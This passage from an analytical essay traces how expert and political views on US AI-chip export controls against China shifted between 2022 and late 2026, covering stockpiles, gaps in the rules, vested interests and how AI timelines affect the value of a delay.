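Beijing's choices have worked in the opposite direction since late 2025. After telling companies to hold off on H200s, it let them buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the American limits and that companies use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that shipments of advanced Chinese AI chips will rise by 83% in 2026 and make up nearly 90% of sales, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies sold 1.6 million chips in 2025, so the forecast implies a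 total market of about 3.3 million in 2026, down from 4 million. The two sources behind this calculation may define the market differently, but it suggests that Chinese suppliers are not yet replacing all the foreign chips that the two governments have kept out.

The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval equal a third of all the compute that China owned in April.

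## Why expert assessments and public attention changed

The two well-known supporters whose views changed most still backed the restrictions, but they came to think that Washington had written and enforced the rules badly, and they wanted stricter ones. The best-known calls for looser rules came from other people, several of them long-standing sceptics. This differs from a common account, in which experts expected in 2022 that the restrictions would cripple China and had given up on them by 2025.

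### Who changed their minds

Gregory Allen, whose CSIS analysis shaped many of the 2022 forecasts, had expected Chinese chip factories to deteriorate without American parts and engineers. In late 2023, after Huawei's phone appeared, he told The Wire China that SMIC's progress had challenged that assumption. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, still expected the parts shortage to force SMIC backward. Allen was already criticising Washington's half measures as "the worst of all possible worlds".

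In the same interview, Allen defended his 2022 analysis by pointing to its title, which referred to choking off China's access to the future of AI, not to crushing it immediately. This defence is fair for AI chips, because the 2022 thresholds froze sales at roughly the level of early 2020 and should have mattered more each year. It doesn't work for chip factories, because he forecast immediate disaster for them.

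Allen was more positive two years later. In his Senate testimony of December 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he again called the implementation flawed but said the restrictions had "contributed significantly" to America's lead in AI. His standard of comparison had changed. He had forecast in 2022 that Chinese production would fall, but he now compared China with what it might have become without restrictions, which is the right test of effectiveness but a much easier one to pass.

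Allen thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the restrictions China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. This seems doubtful, because China would probably have owned the equivalent of 2.4 million to 3 million H100s by spring 2026, and a cluster of a million H100s would have held 33–42% of that total.

Allen's evidence about Huawei is stronger. The company launched a 7 nm phone processor within weeks of Apple in 2018 and a 7 nm AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia. In 2020, the United States cut it off from TSMC. Allen said in August 2025 that Huawei would otherwise be a much greater threat to Nvidia today (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). But the example supports that earlier restriction more than the rules of October 2022.

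Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, who had written of an "industry-wide decapitation" in 2022, changed his view more. In a discussion published as *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), he gave that December's new rules a C+ at best and said it had become clear over the previous 18 months that the restrictions were not slowing Chinese chipmaking as intended. He still thought the 2022 rules were excellent and blamed later delays and concessions to American companies. He wanted Washington to impose its rules on Japanese and Dutch toolmakers instead of negotiating with their governments.

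Chris Miller's views have been steadier. In July 2025 he wrote in AI Frontiers that the restrictions had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking but not the improvement of Chinese models. He argued that SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had had EUV machines. He returned to the subject in November 2026 in *The chip war's next battleground*. According to a Chinese-language summary in World Journal, *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場*, he wrote that China's chip production had not kept up with the AI boom.

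### Sceptics from early on

CSIS published sceptics as well as Allen. Its *Balancing the Ledger*, written after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow Chinese chipmaking "a hypothesis". In 2025, CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by a team that did not include Allen, described the restrictions as "at best a short-term palliative". In a 2026 CSIS paper, the same team concluded that the restrictions' main effect had been to make China adopt its own equipment faster. Allen's 2022 analysis and the 2026 paper reflect the views of different authors rather than of CSIS as a whole, and none of those authors reversed their position.

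The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, wanted to stop sales to the Chinese military but not to the whole country. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) called the policy largely a failure "since day one". ITIF's president took the same view a year later in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026). Castro accepted that the restrictions had delayed Chinese projects and left companies with weaker chips, but argued that delay is not a success if it leaves China with an industry that no longer needs American technology.

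Some supporters were just as consistent. In September 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies set out to rebut what it called a "growing narrative" that the restrictions were futile or self-defeating (FDD (2025)). CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) objected to selling China chips significantly better than Chinese ones.

Some coverage was more pessimistic about the restrictions than the experts it quoted. An article in The Cipher Brief, published about a year after DeepSeek's R1, described the 2022 policy as a bet that looked "a lot shakier" than Washington had expected. But the two specialists it relied on most, Martijn Rasser and James Sanders, favoured keeping the restrictions, and Sanders said they were still effective despite smuggling.

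| Who | Earlier view | Later view | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 2022: immediate disaster for Chinese chipmaking | Dec 2025: flawed, but helped keep the US ahead | More critical, then less |
| Schneider | 2022: "industry-wide decapitation" | Dec 2024: not slowing chipmaking as intended | Much more critical |
| Miller | July 2025: slowed chipmaking, not models | Nov 2026: Chinese chip output lags demand | Little |
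| CSIS sceptics | 2025: short-term relief at best | 2026: mainly sped up Chinese self-reliance | Little |
| ITIF | May 2025: largely a failure | June 2026: increasingly counterproductive | None |

These views come from a few prominent commentators, so they don't show what most experts thought. Schneider and ITIF both called the restrictions a failure, but Schneider thought the rules were too weak and ITIF thought they were too broad.

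### Sheehan's forecast after four years

Matt Sheehan's forecast of October 2022 is the easiest to score, because Sheehan divided it into periods.

| Period | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 years | "Truly devastating" for China's access to advanced chips | Wrong for the first year, partly right after that |
| 1–3 years | The same for its ability to make them | Wrong: SMIC kept making 7 nm chips and improved them |
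| 4–10 years | Effects still deep | Right so far, but the period has only begun |
| 4–10 years | New sources of machines and parts | Partly right |
| Long term | Deeply uncertain | Too early to judge |

Sheehan expected the damage to be worst at first and then gradually ease, but something closer to the reverse happened. Chinese companies legally bought more compute in the first year of the restrictions than in the two years before, and most of the evidence of a shortage dates from 2024 or later.

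He also expected foreign companies to remove American parts from their machines to escape US rules. They had little need to, because the Dutch and Japanese governments let their toolmakers keep selling much of what American companies could not. Washington has since made it harder to avoid the rules this way. Allen explained in the December 2024 discussion that the new rule could cover any chipmaking machine containing a chip made with American equipment, which means nearly every machine in the world. But the rule exempted machines shipped from Japan or the Netherlands.

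### Attention in Congress and the White House

By April 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least six bills to tighten the restrictions. The Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of the policy, lists five, including the MATCH and AI OVERWATCH Acts, and the Chip Security Act is another. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a range of such bills that month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had already called January 2026 an inflection point, citing the return of H200 sales and Congress's growing interest in rented compute.

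The White House gave the subject much less weight. Brookings cites the US trade representative as saying that chip restrictions were not a major topic when President Trump met Xi Jinping in May. The number of bills may reflect this, since Congress has less reason to legislate when BIS is tightening the rules itself, as it did every year from 2022 to 2024.

Congress worked on the chip restrictions throughout 2026, while the White House took them up again only in November, when the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed put them on front pages. Bills and summit agendas are evidence of what politicians care about, but they don't measure public interest.

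Officials must have started work on the November rule before the scandal, although the timing suggests that the scandal produced it. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Schneider points out that a 132-page rule takes more than a long weekend to write. He suspects that someone who wanted the stalled rule to move helped journalists with the story, though he offers no proof. McGuire called the rule the first "signs of life" in about 18 months and complained that people were discussing the scandal instead of the rule's contents. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to calm public anger without provoking Beijing too much.

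GZERO expects the debate to last into the 2028 presidential election, because the scandal has strengthened officials who favour a harder line and Democrats are about to gain power in Congress. Some of the new attention to export restrictions concerns technologies other than chips. American Action Forum notes that the restrictions have spread from chips to chipmaking machines and cloud services, and that in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

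### Forecasts of a halt

Export restrictions can make chips scarcer and more expensive for years without stopping a determined company from making one good chip. Many people had predicted in 2022 that the restrictions would stop China's production of advanced chips, so a single phone containing one was enough to discredit them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis recalled in the December 2024 discussion that everyone panicked at first because the rules seemed to block everything. Once the gaps became clear, Chinese buyers rushed to order.

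This explanation best fits Huawei's phone and YMTC's survival, and it partly fits DeepSeek. Sheehan had written in 2022 that the rules largely deprived China of the compute it needed to train AI at scale, but DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it could buy legally. Some officials had expected a slower process. *Balancing the Ledger* reports the administration was thinking in terms of five years or more, which is longer than most commentators waited before judging the policy.

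### Stockpiles and gaps in the rules

A company that needs 10,000 chips a year and buys 40,000 just before a rule takes effect will not run short until the fifth year, after most commentators have judged the rule. Allen told The Wire China that Tencent expected its A800s and H800s to last several years. Toolmakers described Chinese orders to him as "non-market demand", meaning that customers were buying machines before they had a profitable use for them.

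Stockpiles explain Huawei's AI chip production very well, since foreign processors and memory supplied about two years of it. They explain SMIC's progress less well, because the parts shortage that Estevez expected in 2023 has still not forced the company to shut down or scale back, and its chips have become denser. Supporters of the controls can always claim that a stockpile is about to run out, so the argument is useful only if they say when. Epoch AI expects the foreign stock of high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026, so Huawei's 2027 output of chips with this memory will be a good test of the argument.

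Gaps in the rules and weak enforcement account for even more of China's compute. Miller wrote in July 2025 that enforcement had been much less effective than most observers expected. In his November 2026 essay, he wrote that perhaps more than half of the compute Chinese companies used was in foreign data centres or smuggled. ChinaTalk estimated in April that 36% was rented and 16% smuggled, also more than half in total. McGuire says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies.

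Allen blamed the pace of rule-making. BIS updated its rules once a year, while Chinese customers and their suppliers constantly looked for gaps. Supporters can fairly say that such large gaps kept the policy from properly testing what a shortage would do. But the gaps were part of the policy, and some were deliberate, so supporters can't judge it only by the version they would have preferred.

### A phone and an app

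Anyone could see Huawei's phone and DeepSeek's app, but for years few people tried to count China's chips. Miller's July 2025 article relied on the official number for Huawei, which was far too low. More complete counts, such as McGuire's in December 2025 and ChinaTalk's in April 2026, showed a large shortage despite the higher output.

Those counts strengthened the supporters' case but did not persuade all the critics. In June 2026 Castro still wrote that China had an enormous amount of computing power, much of it unused. Visible products also do little to explain why Allen and Schneider changed their minds, since both mainly cited stockpiling, delays and gaps in the rules. They explain public attention better. An affair and a resignation, rather than a new estimate of China's compute, put the restrictions back on front pages in November 2026.

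### Policy reversals

Washington's reversals made the restrictions look negotiable. In December 2025, on the morning of the day Trump approved H200 sales to China, federal prosecutors in Houston announced that they had broken up an operation to smuggle H100s and H200s, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. Buyers could reasonably conclude that the same chip might be illegal one month and on sale the next. Castro argues that companies can't build billion-dollar businesses on such an unpredictable supply, so they turn to Chinese chips.

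In *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Hsu saw the H200 decision as a sensible recognition that denying China individual chips matters less strategically than it once did. But a government's willingness to sell a chip is weak evidence of the chip's value to the buyer. The administration had trade talks to protect, and Chinese companies were still paying far above list price for H200 servers.

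The criticism of 2023 and 2024 came before Trump returned to office, so the later reversals can't explain it. Allen and Schneider both expected the next administration to be at least as strict. Allen told The Wire China that he didn't expect Republicans to retreat in 2025, and Schneider thought companies and allies would soon have to accept much tougher measures. On AI chips, both predictions were wrong until November 2026.

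### Who gains from each story

Jensen Huang, who called the restrictions a failure, had personally lobbied Trump to loosen them, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). ITIF discloses that corporations are among its funders. Among supporters of restrictions, the American memory maker Micron has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, according to a Reuters report cited by the Internet Governance Project. The act would restrict two of Micron's Chinese competitors, ChangXin Memory and YMTC. McGuire, one of the strongest supporters of the restrictions, worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council.

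Chinese companies have interests too. Huawei gains customers if people believe it has overcome the restrictions, while AI developers that want Nvidia's chips have a reason to stress how much they need them. A company's willingness to spend money is better evidence than its statements, so Moonshot's offer to pay half the price of a rented cluster in advance is more convincing evidence of a shortage than an interview would be.

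Interests also affect what people count as a failure. The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export restrictions since 2010 have cut the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese companies they targeted. The Chinese figure leaves out Huawei, which has no listed shares. More importantly, American companies' losses are a cost of the policy and don't show how many chips China has.

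Critics have also made exaggerated forecasts. Paul Triolo, a consultant, wrote for Asia Society that the October 2022 rules would cripple American toolmakers. The three largest earned a smaller share of their revenue in China in fiscal 2023, according to their annual reports, but that share rose sharply in fiscal 2024. The first two years of restrictions did not do them serious damage, though the MATCH Act still could.

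### What is a delay worth?

People who agree that the restrictions set China back by a year can still disagree about whether that matters if they have different expectations of when AI will become powerful enough to change the balance between countries. A one-year lead covers a third of the remaining time if that happens in three years, but only a twentieth if it takes 20.

The National Security Council decided on the 2022 rules because it had concluded that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, according to Miller's account, cited in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). At the time, many experts believed in scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing.

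ChatGPT's release a few weeks after the rules may have changed what officials wanted from them. Allen suggested in 2023 that officials had expected to have more time to slow China down, and now wanted China to miss the boom in language models. If so, they were judging rules designed for the long term by a much shorter deadline.

Among people concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, some argue that chip policy matters less than its supporters think, whenever powerful AI arrives:

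- If AI takes off within a few years, new chip factories will open too late to affect the outcome, so the location of the chips is already largely settled.
- If AI improves gradually, it will spread everywhere long before extra growth gives one country a decisive advantage. Countries will then gain most by putting AI to good use, whoever owns the chips.

They say that in both cases chips tend to go to the buyers who will pay most, and that a ban acts like a tax that slows this flow but can't stop it. They add that chips a quarter as efficient as the best are still worth running if electricity costs less than a quarter as much.

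The claim about electricity is weak because power is a small part of the cost. An H100 that draws 700 watts all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $490, while the chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Supporters of the restrictions reply that this argument leaves out the possibility that powerful AI arrives between 2025 and 2035, which would be late enough for the restrictions to affect it but too early for China to catch up in chipmaking. They also argue that owning chips can't be separated from using AI, because a country with ten times as much compute could run ten times as many AI agents, even if both countries' models were equally good.

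They also point out that different restrictions take effect at different speeds. A company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install AI chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them, so a rule on chips affects new models after one to two and a half years. A rule on chipmaking machines must first reduce chip production, and it affects models one or two years after that. By this estimate, a 2025 change to the rules on chips would begin to affect Chinese models in about 2027, and a change to the rules on machines would do so in about 2030.

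This reply persuaded at least one sceptic that restrictions on chips could matter. The sceptic still objected that restrictions on chipmaking machines whose effects begin in 2030 are little use to anyone who expects the decisive developments by then. The objection is sound, and the best choice of restriction therefore depends on when powerful AI is expected. People who expect it within two or three years should care most about finished chips, memory and rented compute, while those who expect it in the late 2030s should care more about lithography machines. The 2019 ban on EUV lithography machines, for example, had little visible effect for several years but is now one of the main limits on Huawei's chips.

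Expectations about AI help explain why people disagree about the restrictions, but there is less evidence that these expectations caused anyone to change sides. The Internet Governance Project rejects the idea of a race to superintelligence and opposes the restrictions. It also thinks the debate has moved from whether the restrictions can contain China to how long they can delay it. Rasser accepts that they only delay China, but considers the delay valuable if the United States uses it to extend its lead and strengthen its alliances.
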